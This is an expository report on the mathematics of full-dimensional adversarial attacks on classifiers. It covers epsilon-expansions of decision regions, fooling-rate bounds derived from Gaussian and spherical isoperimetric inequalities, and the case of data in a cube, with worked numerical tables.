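# Full-dimensional adversarial attacks: the epsilon-expansion of a decision region and the bounds on its fooling rate

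## The attackable set and the fooling rate

In a full-dimensional adversarial attack, an attacker tries to change a machine learning classifier's output by altering its input in any direction, up to a small fixed size. The attack can succeed only on inputs that lie close enough to the region the attacker is aiming for, and the share of such inputs is the optimal fooling rate. Since 2018, several research groups have proved limits on this rate that hold for every classifier on a given kind of data. Most of their proofs use the isoperimetric inequality, an older result in geometry that gives the least amount a set of a given size can grow when it is expanded by a fixed distance in every direction.

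A classifier is a function that gives every input one label from a fixed set. The input to an image classifier is a list of d pixel values, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. For MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, d is 784. For photographs from the larger ImageNet collection, d is about 150,000. The classifier divides the space into decision regions, one per label, and an attack moves a point from one region into another.

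A perturbation is the change v that the attacker adds to the input. Its size depends on the norm, the rule used to measure a vector's length. Unless otherwise stated, this report uses the Euclidean norm ‖v‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Other norms, such as the largest change to any single pixel, lead to different bounds. The attacker's budget ε is the maximum length of a perturbation.

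### The ε-expansion of a region

Suppose the attacker wants to move inputs into one region in particular. Call this target region C and everything outside it C'. An input x is within the attacker's reach if some perturbation v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε puts x + v inside C. The set of all such inputs, which includes C itself, is the ε-expansion

C^ε = C + εB = {c + u : c in C, ‖u‖ ≤ ε},

where B is the unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most 1. The plus sign means that one takes every point of C and adds to it every vector of length up to ε, so that the region swells by a layer of thickness ε. To check that the formula picks out the right points, take x = c + u. Subtracting u brings x back to c, and −u is no longer than u, so the attacker can afford the move. In the other direction, if x + v = c for some c in C, then x = c − v, which is a point of C plus a vector of length at most ε.

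The attackable set can also be described by distance. The distance from x to C is the greatest lower bound of the distances from x to the individual points of C. If the attacker can reach C from x, this distance is at most ε. For the converse, suppose the distance is at most ε and C is closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary. Then some point y of C is nearest to x, and the perturbation v = y − x has size at most ε and moves x to y. So for a closed target region, the attacker can move x into C exactly when the distance from x to C is at most ε. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also uses this equality between the two sets.

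If the target region is not closed, the two descriptions can disagree, but only about points at distance exactly ε from it. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, give the example of the interval from 0 to 1 with 0 left out. The point −ε is at distance exactly ε from this interval, but a move of length ε takes it only to 0, which is not in the interval. If the data have a probability density, such points have probability zero. Target regions are usually defined as the points where some continuous score f(x) is zero or negative, and these regions are closed.

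A larger region has a larger expansion, which matters when there are more than two labels. An attacker who accepts any wrong label can target all the other decision regions together, and can reach them from at least as many inputs as an attacker who wants one specific wrong label.

### From the expansion to a rate

Let μ be the probability distribution of the inputs, so that μ(A) is the probability that a random input X falls in a set A, and write p = μ(C). The optimal fooling rate is the conditional probability

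FR(ε) = P(X in C^ε given X in C').

By the definition of conditional probability this is the probability of lying both in C^ε and outside C, divided by the probability of lying outside C. The denominator is 1 − p. Since C^ε contains all of C, the numerator is μ(C^ε) − p. Therefore

FR(ε) = (μ(C^ε) − p) / (1 − p).

For example, if p = 0.1 and μ(C^ε) = 0.55, the fooling rate is 0.45/0.9, or one half. The expansion contains 55% of all inputs, but 10% were already in C and needed no attack. For fixed p, the formula converts any bound on the expansion's probability into a bound on the fooling rate, and vice versa.

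Any attack is a rule that sends each x in C' to some point at distance at most ε. No rule succeeds on an input outside C^ε, and the rule that sends x to the nearest point of C succeeds on every input inside it. FR(ε) is therefore the maximum success rate of any attack, and the nearest-point rule attains it. Randomising does not help, because every random choice fails on an input that has no point of C within distance ε.

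The definition leaves out access to gradients, the number of queries to the classifier and computing time, all of which constrain real attackers. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so nobody should expect a fast method that always finds it. They estimated the distance with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss and then returns to the permitted set. The success rate of such a search is a lower bound on FR(ε), because a perturbation within the budget may still exist when the search fails.

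### Attacks confined to a subspace

*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) studies attackers who may move only within a subspace V of dimension k. The ordinary, full-dimensional attack is the case V = R^d, the whole input space. The paper's motivation was the success of black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a classifier but cannot look inside it. One such attack, SimBA, changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of the about 150,000 in an ImageNet picture and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

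Let C_V^ε be the set of inputs from which some perturbation in V of length at most ε leads into C. The zero perturbation belongs to every subspace, and every perturbation in V is also one in R^d, so

C ⊆ C_V^ε ⊆ C^ε.

A confined attacker can thus never exceed the full fooling rate, so a guarantee against full-dimensional attacks also covers confined ones. A lower bound on the full fooling rate, however, need not hold for confined attacks. If the border of C is flat and V runs parallel to it, no perturbation in V, however large, moves a point closer to C. Proofs about the ordinary ε-expansion do not settle the subspace problem, because C_V^ε thickens C only in some directions, and in the parallel case does not thicken it at all.

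A linear classifier shows how much the confinement costs. Let the data follow the standard Gaussian distribution N(0, I), in which each of the d coordinates is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the border of C be flat and pass through the origin, so that C is the half-space of points x with x·w ≤ 0 for some vector w of length 1. Half of the data then lie in C. A point x outside C is at distance x·w from it, the shortest way in being straight against w. The quantity X·w is itself a standard normal variable, whatever d is. With Φ(t) for the probability that such a variable is at most t, the attacker succeeds when X·w lies between 0 and ε, and so

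FR(ε) = (Φ(ε) − Φ(0)) / (1/2) = 2Φ(ε) − 1.

The fooling rate is about 68% at ε = 1 and about 95% at ε = 2. A typical input has length about √d, which is 28 for d = 784, so an attacker who can change an input by up to 1/28 of its length fools the classifier on about two thirds of the inputs outside C. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives the same expression for a flat border through the origin.

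If the attacker is confined to V, a perturbation of length ε can lower x·w by at most εs, where s is the length of w's projection onto V. The fooling rate becomes 2Φ(εs) − 1. For a random k-dimensional subspace, the average of s² is k/d, because w's squared length is on average spread evenly over d perpendicular directions, and V contains k of them. When k is not too small, s is therefore close to √(k/d), and the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/k) times as long to fool the same 68%. With d = 784 and k = 28, the factor is 5.3. With a single random direction, it is of the order of 28, so the perturbation must be comparable in length to the input itself. This is why random noise is a poor attack on a linear classifier.

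The factor √(d/k) also holds approximately without the Gaussian assumption. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for any classifier with flat borders and any single input. For random subspaces of at least 250 dimensions, they showed that the ratio of the smallest perturbation within the subspace to the smallest perturbation overall is between about 0.89 and 1.14 times √(d/k), with probability above 70% for two classes. An attacker restricted to a subspace with one hundredth of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as large. They remark that a perturbation of that size might still go unnoticed in complex images.

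### Four quantities that researchers bound

The literature uses "adversarial risk" and "robustness" for several different things, and a theorem about one of them can be false of another. A spam filter with one-dimensional inputs is enough to show the differences. The filter reduces each message to a score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Messages that score above 5 are spam, but the filter accepts everything up to 6 and flags the rest. A spammer can shift a score by ε = 1 and wants to get into the accepted region C, which runs from 0 to 6 and has probability p = 0.6. Its ε-expansion C^ε runs from 0 to 7.

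| Quantity | What counts in the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal fooling rate, FR(1) | Of the flagged messages (6 to 10), those that can reach the accepted region (6 to 7) | 25% |
| Adversarial error | Of all messages, those that the filter already mislabels or that an attacker can make it mislabel (5 to 7) | 20% |
| Adversarial error for the class "spam" | Of the real spam (5 to 10), the messages that get through or can get through (5 to 7) | 40% |
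| Average distance to C | The mean of the score minus 6, over flagged messages | 2 |

FR compares the classifier's output before and after the attack, without using the true labels. Dohmatob and colleagues remark that ignoring the true labels hardly matters for a very accurate classifier. The example supports this, since all three percentages in the table become 20% if the filter's threshold moves from 6 to the correct value of 5.

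Adversarial error does use true labels, so its definition must specify whether to use the label of the original message or the altered one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in use on this basis in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. The 20% in the table uses the original message's label. With the altered message's label, the figure is 30%, because a harmless message that scores 4.5 can move to 5.5, where it is real spam that the filter accepts. The gap is wider for the perfect filter, which has its threshold at 5. Its adversarial error is still 20% with the original label but zero with the altered label, because it makes no errors anywhere and so no message can move into one. Pydi and Jog observe that adversarial error with the original label can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart.

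Diochnos and colleagues prefer the second version because only it ensures that the attack ends in a real mistake. The two versions agree when small changes never alter the true label, which is a fair assumption for photographs that look the same to a person, but not in general. Diochnos and colleagues compared the versions on a textbook learning problem over strings of bits, using hypotheses produced by two standard algorithms, and sometimes got significantly different values.

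The second version can also be written as an expansion. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier mislabels. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, define adversarial risk as μ(E^ε), the probability of the ε-expansion of E. Here E takes the place of the target region, so a theorem about expansions applies to both error sets and decision regions. The adversarial risk is then p + (1 − p)FR(ε), where p is now the ordinary error rate.

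*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) uses the class-conditional quantity. It fixes a true class, takes as its target the "bad set" of all inputs to which the classifier gives any other label, and measures the expansion of that set under the distribution of the true class alone. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) bounds a probability of the same kind. Averaging the class-conditional values, weighted by class frequency, gives the adversarial error judged by the original input's label. If half of the messages are spam, with a value of 40%, and half are harmless, with a value of zero, the adversarial error is 20%. The 40% includes the fifth of spam that got through without an attack. The conversion formula removes that fifth and gives the share of correctly flagged spam that an attacker can get past the filter, (0.4 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2)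 = 25%.

Mahloujifar and colleagues express the mean distance from a random input to C as the integral of 1 − μ(C^z) over all budgets z from 0 upwards. In the example, this gives 0.8 over all messages, with accepted ones counted as zero, and dividing by the 40% of messages outside C gives the mean of 2 in the table. This mean does not determine the fooling rate at a particular budget. If every flagged message lay at distance 2 from the accepted region, the fooling rate at a budget of 1 would be zero, but if half lay at 0.5 and half at 3.5, it would be 50%. A mean distance D over the inputs in C' does give a weak lower bound, FR(ε) ≥ 1 − D/ε, because the mean would exceed D if a share of more than D/ε lay at distances above ε. In experiments on synthetic data, Gilmer and colleagues found that the distances cluster tightly around the mean. In such a case, the mean is close to the largest budget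 that the classifier can withstand.

### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose that, for a certain data distribution, every set of probability p has an ε-expansion of probability at least m. Then FR(ε) ≥ (m − p)/(1 − p) for every classifier whose target region has probability p. This bound holds regardless of the network's architecture, training or built-in defences, because the only property of the region it uses is its probability. For standard Gaussian data, the half-space has the smallest expansion of all sets with its probability, so the 68% in the linear example is the lowest fooling rate possible at ε = 1 for any classifier whose target region holds half of the data. A lower rate requires either a rarer target region, which for an error set means fewer errors, or data that violate the theorem's assumption.

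A lower bound on the fooling rate shows that adversarial perturbations exist. It does not show that an attacker can find them with limited queries and computing time, or that a perturbation of length ε would go unnoticed. Some papers bound robustness instead, which reverses the direction of the bound, so the "upper bounds on robustness" of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi are lower bounds on fooling.

An upper bound FR(ε) ≤ u guarantees that at least a share 1 − u of the inputs outside C lie farther than ε from C, so no attack with budget ε can move them into it. In the linear example, a budget of 0.1 gives a fooling rate of 8%, so 92% of the inputs outside C are safe at that budget. Upper bounds need more information than lower bounds do. Knowing μ and p is never enough, because a region of small probability can consist of thin parallel sheets spaced less than 2ε apart, which puts every input within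 ε of a sheet. Ruling this out requires knowing something about the region's shape or the function that defines it.

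## The Gaussian bound and why half-spaces attain it

For Gaussian data, no region has a smaller ε-expansion than a half-space of the same probability. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell proved in the early 1970s and Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved independently at about the same time. It holds for any region to which the distribution assigns a probability, including the decision regions of every classifier, however irregular their borders.

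Let the data follow N(0, σ²I), which differs from the standard Gaussian only in that each coordinate has standard deviation σ instead of 1. The function Φ^{-1} reverses Φ: it turns a probability into the point on the standard normal scale with that much probability below it. For example, Φ^{-1}(0.5) = 0 and Φ^{-1}(0.01) = −2.33. For a target region C of probability p, the inequality is

μ(C^ε) ≥ Φ(Φ^{-1}(p) + ε/σ),

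with equality when C is a half-space. The equality is easy to check. If w is a vector of length 1, then X·w is normal with standard deviation σ, so the half-space of points with x·w ≤ σΦ^{-1}(p) has probability p. Expanding it by ε moves its flat border outwards by ε, which is ε/σ standard deviations. Latała, in *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, states the theorem for σ = 1, and dividing every length by σ gives the general case. A mean other than zero shifts the data and the regions together and changes nothing.

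### The lowest possible fooling rate

Putting the inequality into the formula for the fooling rate gives

FR(ε) ≥ (Φ(Φ^{-1}(p) + ε/σ) − p) / (1 − p).

Half-spaces attain the right-hand side, so it is the exact minimum over all target regions of probability p. When p = 1/2 and σ = 1, it equals 2Φ(ε) − 1, the rate found earlier for a flat border through the origin.

Take p = 0.01, σ = 1 and ε = 2. Then Φ^{-1}(p) + ε = −0.33, and Φ(−0.33) is about 0.37, so the expansion of any region that holds 1% of the data holds at least 37% of the data. Excluding the 1% that needed no attack, the minimum fooling rate is still 37% after rounding. The table gives the minimum for other values, all with σ = 1.

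| Probability of the target region, p | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 95% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 74% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 37% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 14% | 46% | 82% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% | 23% |

A rarer target region helps the defender, but the minimum fooling rate falls slowly. At ε = 4, making the region ten thousand times rarer, from 1% of the data to one in a million, lowers the minimum only from 95% to 23%.

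Solving the same formula for p gives the accuracy a classifier needs to limit its adversarial error. Let C be the set of inputs that the classifier mislabels, so that μ(C^ε) is the adversarial error. To keep this below q, the ordinary error rate must be at most Φ(Φ^{-1}(q) − ε/σ). For an adversarial error of 1% at ε = 2 and σ = 1, the limit is about 8 errors per million inputs. A classifier that meets this requirement may still have an adversarial error above q, because its errors may not form a half-space.

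If each class is Gaussian but the data as a whole are not, the inequality applies to each class separately. Then p is the classifier's error rate on a class, and the inequality bounds the adversarial error on that class.

### Lévy's inequality on the sphere

The original proofs start from Paul Lévy's inequality, which states that, of all sets covering a given share of a sphere's surface, a cap has the smallest ε-expansion. A cap is the part of the surface on one side of a flat cut, and it is the spherical counterpart of a half-space.

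Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, proves this by reflections. He writes out the proof for sets that cover half of the sphere and notes that it extends almost word for word to other sizes. Let A be a set on the sphere, and let H be the cap with the same area as A, centred at a chosen pole. A flat mirror through the centre of the sphere divides it into a near side, which contains the pole, and a far side. The reflection step replaces each point of A on the far side with its mirror image, unless that image is already in A. All other points of A stay where they are.

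The rearranged set has the same area as A, because reflection preserves area and no point lands where another already is. It also overlaps H at least as much as A does, because points move only towards the pole.

The expansion of the rearranged A is also no larger than that of A. To prove this, we apply the same rearrangement to A^ε, which keeps its area, and show that the result contains the expansion of the rearranged A. Let x be any point of the rearranged A, and consider the disc of radius ε around it.

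- If x and its mirror image both belong to A, then A^ε contains the discs around both. Every point of these discs has its image in A^ε as well, so none of them moves.
- If only one of the two belongs to A, then x lies on the near side, and A^ε contains either the disc around x or the disc around its image. Rearranging a disc centred on the near side leaves it in place, and rearranging one centred on the far side flips it across the mirror. Either way, the disc around x ends up inside the rearranged A^ε.

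Both cases use the fact that two points on the same side of a mirror are closer to each other than either is to the other's reflection.

The last step of the proof compares all closed sets with the given area. A compactness argument shows that at least one of them has the smallest possible expansion, and that one of these minimizers, A, overlaps H the most. If A left some of H uncovered, H would contain a small disc free of A. Since A and H have equal areas, A would also have positive area in some disc of the same size outside H. Rearranging A with the mirror that swaps the two discs would then give a set that still has the smallest possible expansion but overlaps H more than A does, which contradicts the choice of A. So A covers all of H, and because the areas are equal, A is the cap H apart from a set of area zero.

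### From the sphere to the Gaussian

The proof treats Gaussian data as the limit of a projection from a high-dimensional sphere. For a uniformly random point on the sphere of radius √N in N-dimensional space, the distribution of the first d coordinates tends to N(0, I) in d dimensions as N grows with d fixed.

*High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry* (Kavruk, 2010) finds the distribution of a single coordinate by slicing the sphere. The points whose first coordinate is t form a smaller sphere of radius √(N − t²). The ratio of the first coordinate's density at t to its density at 0 is therefore (1 − t²/N)^{(N−3)/2}. As N grows, this ratio tends to e^{−t²/2}, the shape of the normal curve. At t = 1, the ratio is 0.614 for N = 100, and its limit is 0.607.

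A shorter argument handles several coordinates at once. Drawing N independent standard normal values and rescaling the vector to length √N gives a uniform point on the sphere. For large N the vector's length is already close to √N, so the rescaling hardly changes it, and the first d coordinates remain almost exactly independent standard normals. Many texts call this limit Poincaré's theorem. *Metric measure geometry* (2014) calls it the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution law and notes that there is no evidence that Poincaré proved it.

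Aubrun (2020), in *Concentration of measure in probability and high-dimensional statistical learning*, takes the limit of Lévy's inequality. Let σ = 1, let C be a region in d dimensions with probability p, and let b be slightly less than a = Φ^{-1}(p). On the large sphere, let C* be the set of points whose first d coordinates form a point in C, and let H* be the set of points whose first coordinate is at most b. H* is a cap because a single flat cut defines it.

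1. For large N, C* covers a share of the sphere close to p, and H* covers a share close to Φ(b), which is less than p. So C* is larger than H*.
2. By Lévy's inequality, the ε-expansion of C* is at least as large as the ε-expansion of H*.
3. Dropping coordinates never increases the distance between two points. Any point within ε of C* therefore has its first d coordinates within ε of C, and so, in the limit, the expansion of C* covers a share of at most μ(C^ε).
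4. The expansion of H* is a larger cap, with its cut close to b + ε. The cut is not exactly there, because the surface curves, but the discrepancy vanishes as the radius √N grows. The cap's share tends to Φ(b + ε).

Together these steps give μ(C^ε) ≥ Φ(b + ε). Letting b approach a gives the inequality μ(C^ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε). The extremal caps of the sphere correspond to half-spaces because H* contains exactly the points of the sphere that project into the half-space where the first coordinate is at most b. *Isoperimetric profile of radial probability measures on Euclidean spaces* (2012) derives bounds from Lévy's inequality in the same way for other distributions whose density depends only on the distance from the origin.

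Other proofs do not use the sphere. In the early 1980s Antoine Ehrhard found a symmetrisation procedure for Gaussian space that reshapes a set step by step into a half-space without changing its probability or enlarging its expansion. Sergey Bobkov started from an inequality for functions on two points, extended it to products of two-point spaces, and used the central limit theorem to obtain the Gaussian case. *Isoperimetric and stable sets for log-concave perturbations of Gaussian measures* (2014) also lists a proof by Bakry and Ledoux that uses a diffusion process and a variational proof by Morgan.

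### Why the dimension drops out

The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions d. If a classifier in d dimensions is given one more coordinate that it ignores, the probabilities of its target region and of that region's expansion stay the same, so the lowest possible fooling rate cannot rise with the dimension. The theorem shows that it cannot fall either. More dimensions allow more shapes, but none gives a lower fooling rate than a half-space of the same probability, and a half-space's expansion depends on only one coordinate.

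The inequality has an equivalent form for small ε, in which a region of probability p gains at least about ε·φ(Φ^{-1}(p)), where φ is the standard normal density and σ = 1. Yu (2025) points out in *Large Deviations Principle for Isoperimetry and Its Equivalence to Nonlinear Log-Sobolev Inequalities* that this minimum rate of growth is the same in every dimension. The minimum rate is 0.027 per unit of budget for p = 0.01 and 0.40 for p = 0.5. The expansion of a rare region therefore starts slowly and speeds up as it reaches the bulk of the data. This is why, in the table's row for p = 0.01, the first unit of budget adds 8 percentage points, the second 29 and the third 38.

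The thin-layer form also implies the full inequality. Let a(ε) = Φ^{-1}(μ(C^ε)), the border position of a half-space with the same probability as the expansion. If the expansion gains probability at a rate of at least φ(a(ε)), then a(ε) increases at a rate of at least 1, so a(ε) ≥ a(0) + ε.

High dimension matters when we compare the budget with the size of the input. When σ = 1, most inputs have length close to √d. Aubrun uses the isoperimetric inequality to show that the length exceeds √d + t with probability at most ½e^{−t²/2}, and that the same bound holds for the probability that it falls below √(d − 1) − t. For d = 784, taking t = 3 shows that at least 98.9% of inputs have a length between about 25 and 31.

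An attacker who wants to move 75% of inputs into a half-space of probability 0.01 needs ε = 3 in any dimension, but the relative change is smaller in higher dimensions because the inputs are typically longer. For d = 784, the typical length is 28 and the change is about 11%. For d = 150,528, the size of a common ImageNet input, the typical length is 388 and the change is 0.8%. If that change is spread evenly over the 150,528 coordinates, it alters each one by less than a hundredth of its standard deviation.

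The inequality applies to noisy copies of a single photograph if the noise is Gaussian, even though photographs themselves do not follow a Gaussian distribution. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) add noise from N(0, σ²I) to a correctly classified image and assume that the correct label stays the same. If the classifier mislabels a share p < 1/2 of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ^{-1}(p) of an error.

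For an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23. In three dimensions the noise would typically have length 0.17, so an error 0.23 away would be unremarkable. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 dimensions, and the same noise there has length 5.54, more than twenty times the distance to an error. The guarantee applies to the noisy copies. The clean image is also 0.23 from an error if the error set is a half-space, but for other shapes the theorem gives no distance for any single image.

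In this setting too, moving errors farther away requires a very low error rate. Ford and colleagues calculate that, even with noise as strong as σ = 0.6, the error rate in noise must fall below 10^{-15} before the distance to the nearest error can exceed 5.

### What other shapes cost the defender

A defender whose target region has any other shape faces a higher fooling rate. Consider a ball centred at the origin whose radius R is chosen so that it holds 1% of the data. Its ε-expansion is the ball of radius R + ε, so what matters is how the length ‖X‖ varies. The squared length has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Since ‖X‖ is close to √d + (‖X‖² − d)/(2√d), the length itself has a standard deviation of about √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.71, and in high dimension its distribution is nearly normal. The coordinate X·w that decides membership of a half-space has standard deviation 1. A move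 of length ε therefore covers ε standard deviations against a half-space but √2·ε against the ball, and

μ(C^ε) ≈ Φ(Φ^{-1}(p) + √2·ε).

For p = 0.01 and ε = 2, this formula gives a fooling rate of about 69% for the ball, against 37% for the half-space. At d = 784, the ball's rate is about 70%. For the same fooling rate, the perturbation needed against the ball is only 71% as large as the one needed against a half-space. The same formula holds when the target region is everything outside a large centred ball, because the data lie in a thin shell and a radial move crosses that shell equally fast inward or outward.

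Splitting a region into pieces also enlarges its ε-expansion. The table compares four regions that each hold 1% of the data, with σ = 1.

| Target region, p = 0.01 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 8% | 37% | 75% |
| Two half-spaces on opposite sides, 0.5% each | 11% | 56% | 100% |
| Centred ball, high dimension | 17% | 69% | 97% |
| Ten half-spaces in perpendicular directions, about 0.1% each | 16% | 77% | 99.8% |

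Each of the ten half-spaces in the last row is 3.09 standard deviations from the centre, farther than the single half-space in the first row, which is at 2.33. But an attacker only has to reach the closest one, and with ten directions to choose from, one is usually within range. So a classifier whose rare errors are scattered in many directions is easier to attack than its error rate alone would suggest.

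Barchiesi and Julin (2016), in *Robustness of the Gaussian concentration inequality and the Brunn-Minkowski inequality*, note that only half-spaces give equality. They prove that, for any other region in two or more dimensions, the probability of the expansion exceeds the half-space value by at least α² times a positive factor, which depends on p and ε but not on the dimension. Here α is the probability of the set of points on which the region and the best-fitting half-space of the same probability disagree. The square is the best possible power, so the excess may be very small for a region that is nearly a half-space.

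The factor is far too small for practical use. With Barchiesi and Julin's constant, the guaranteed penalty for p = 1/2 and ε = 1 is below 2 in 100 billion, though they say the constant is not optimal. For a particular region, a direct calculation like those in the table is much more informative.

Half-spaces are not extremal for every data distribution. *Isoperimetric and stable sets for log-concave perturbations of Gaussian measures* describes a theorem by Bobkov about data whose coordinates are independent and share one symmetric distribution. If every half-space with its border perpendicular to a coordinate axis is extremal for such data, the distribution must be Gaussian. Yu lists the Gaussian among the few distributions whose extremal sets are known exactly, along with the uniform distribution on a sphere and a class of distributions on the line.

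### Unequal variances

The coordinates of real data have different variances and are correlated with one another. A Gaussian distribution with these properties has a covariance matrix Σ in place of σ²I. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ... ≥ λ_d are the variances along those directions. The bound becomes

μ(C^ε) ≥ Φ(Φ^{-1}(p) + ε/√λ₁),

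so the largest standard deviation, √λ₁, takes the place of σ, in the formula for the minimum fooling rate as well.

The proof relies on every Gaussian vector being a linear image of a standard one. After a shift to mean zero, X = Σ^{1/2}Z, where Z follows N(0, I) and Σ^{1/2} stretches space by √λᵢ along the i-th eigenvector. Let K be the set of all z for which Σ^{1/2}z lies in C, so that K has probability p under the standard Gaussian. Σ^{1/2} multiplies lengths by at most √λ₁, so if z lies within ε/√λ₁ of some point k in K, then Σ^{1/2}z lies within ε of Σ^{1/2}k, which is in C. C^ε is therefore at least as probable as the expansion of K by ε/√λ₁, to which the standard inequality applies.

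A half-space whose border is perpendicular to the first eigenvector gives equality, because the data have standard deviation √λ₁ along that eigenvector. If the border is perpendicular to another unit vector w, the standard deviation along w is √(wᵀΣw), which is smaller, so the shift, ε divided by the standard deviation, is larger. The defender's best region therefore has its border perpendicular to the direction in which the data vary most.

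Suppose d = 784, with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along all the others. With p = 0.01, a half-space across the wide direction has its border 23.3 from the mean, while one across any other eigenvector has its border only 2.33 away. The theorem's bound must hold for both, so it guarantees only that at least half of the inputs lie within 23.3 of the target region. A typical input is about 30 from the mean, so a change of that size goes most of the way toward replacing it with a different input.

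Let k be the total variance λ₁ + ... + λ_d divided by λ₁. A typical input lies about √(kλ₁) from the mean. By the theorem, half of the inputs lie within −Φ^{-1}(p)·√λ₁ of the target region, which is −Φ^{-1}(p)/√k times the typical distance from the mean. If all variances are equal, k is d, and this ratio is small in high dimension. If a single direction carries a tenth of the total variance, k is 10 however many pixels there are, and for p = 0.01 the ratio is 0.74. High dimension therefore makes the guaranteed attacks relatively small only when the variance is spread over many directions. Gilmer and colleagues, who proved a theorem for spheres, thought it plausible that a similar one would hold for Gaussian data under a condition of this kind.

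The variance of MNIST's handwritten digits differs greatly between directions. Gilmer and colleagues found that the first 100 of the 784 principal directions (the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix) account for most of the variation. They used two half-spaces to show how this affects distances. The first has its border perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance and contains 1% of the images, and the average distance from a test image to it is 6.59. The second has its border perpendicular to a direction of low variance and contains only 0.01% of the images, yet the average distance to it is 0.084, almost eighty times shorter.

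The more distant half-space contains 1% of the MNIST images and lies at an average distance of 6.59, so no one can prove from the error rate alone that every error set of that size lies closer. However, this half-space is not the error set of any trained classifier. If the digits differ along directions of low variance, an accurate classifier has to place borders across those directions, and an attacker may then need a much smaller budget than the bound allows.

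## Uniform data on the sphere and the cube

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so images lie inside a cube, whereas a Gaussian distribution is unbounded. Shafahi and colleagues proved bounds for data in the cube and, as a simpler first case, for data on the surface of a sphere. The Gaussian bound depends on how much of the data the target region contains, so if that region is an error set, it gives no limit for a classifier without errors. The bounds of Shafahi and colleagues depend instead on the share of the whole space that the classifier assigns to a class, whether or not any data lie there. They therefore hold even for a perfect classifier, but they weaken when the data are concentrated in a small part of the space.

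### The sphere

The geodesic distance between two points on a sphere is the length of the shortest arc between them along the surface. The straight line between them is shorter, so two points within geodesic distance ε are also within Euclidean distance ε. Any guarantee that geodesic attacks exist therefore also applies to Euclidean attacks.

Let the inputs lie on the sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and choose a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the surface. Only one class can take up more than half, so at least one class always qualifies. The theorem concerns a random input from class c. With probability at least

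1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2),

either the classifier already mislabels this input or some point within ε of it has a different label. The density factor V_c is the highest density of the class divided by the density of the uniform distribution on the sphere. It equals 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole sphere and 100 for a class spread evenly over one hundredth of it.

The proof has three steps.

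1. Let the target region C be everything that the classifier does not label c. C covers at least half of the sphere, so by Lévy's inequality its ε-expansion covers at least as much as the ε-expansion of a half-sphere.
2. The ε-expansion of a half-sphere misses only a cap, the points more than ε beyond the equator. This cap covers a share of at most √(π/8)·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).
3. No part of the sphere can contain more than V_c times its own share of the class. The inputs that are safe from attack therefore have probability at most V_c times the share in step 2.

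The cap is small because the slices of a high-dimensional sphere shrink very quickly with distance from its equator. For d = 500, the slice 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) above the equator is roughly 1/23,000 the size of the equator.

With d = 500 and ε = 0.2, the share in step 2 is 0.000029. If the class is uniform, then for at least 99.997% of its inputs, the classifier either mislabels the input or assigns a different label to some point within 0.2 of it. Two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart, so the attacker needs to move an input by at most about a seventh of that distance. With a density factor of 1,000, the lower bound falls to 97%, and at a factor of about 34,000 it reaches zero.

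A class can have a density factor of this size and still look large. For example, a class spread evenly over all points more than 0.18 above the equator includes everything within 79 degrees of the pole, but in 500 dimensions this is only about 1/36,000 of the sphere. A classifier with its border on the equator leaves every input of the class at least 0.18 from the border, so no geodesic attack with a smaller budget succeeds. The theorem's guarantee becomes positive at a budget of about 0.20, so the density factor weakens the theorem very little for this class.

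### Why the cube has no single best shape

Lévy's inequality can be proved by reflecting the sphere across hyperplanes through its centre, and the sphere is symmetric about every such hyperplane. A cube has only finitely many symmetries, which is one of the main obstacles to a similar proof, according to *On the relative isoperimetric problem for the cube* (2023).

The best shape also changes with the volume of the region. For a very small ε, the volume that a region gains is ε times the area of its border inside the cube. The parts of its surface that lie on the cube's faces add nothing, because there are no inputs beyond them. A small region therefore does best in a corner, where three faces enclose it. Deng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Relative isoperimetry in the three-dimensional cube*, prove which shapes have the smallest border in three dimensions, confirming an older conjecture. The best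 shape is an eighth of a ball in a corner up to volume 4π/81, or 0.155, then a quarter of a cylinder along an edge up to 1/π, or 0.318, and then a flat slab against a face up to one half. The formulas for the three border areas give these values:

| Volume of the region | Eighth-ball in a corner | Quarter-cylinder along an edge | Slab against a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1 |
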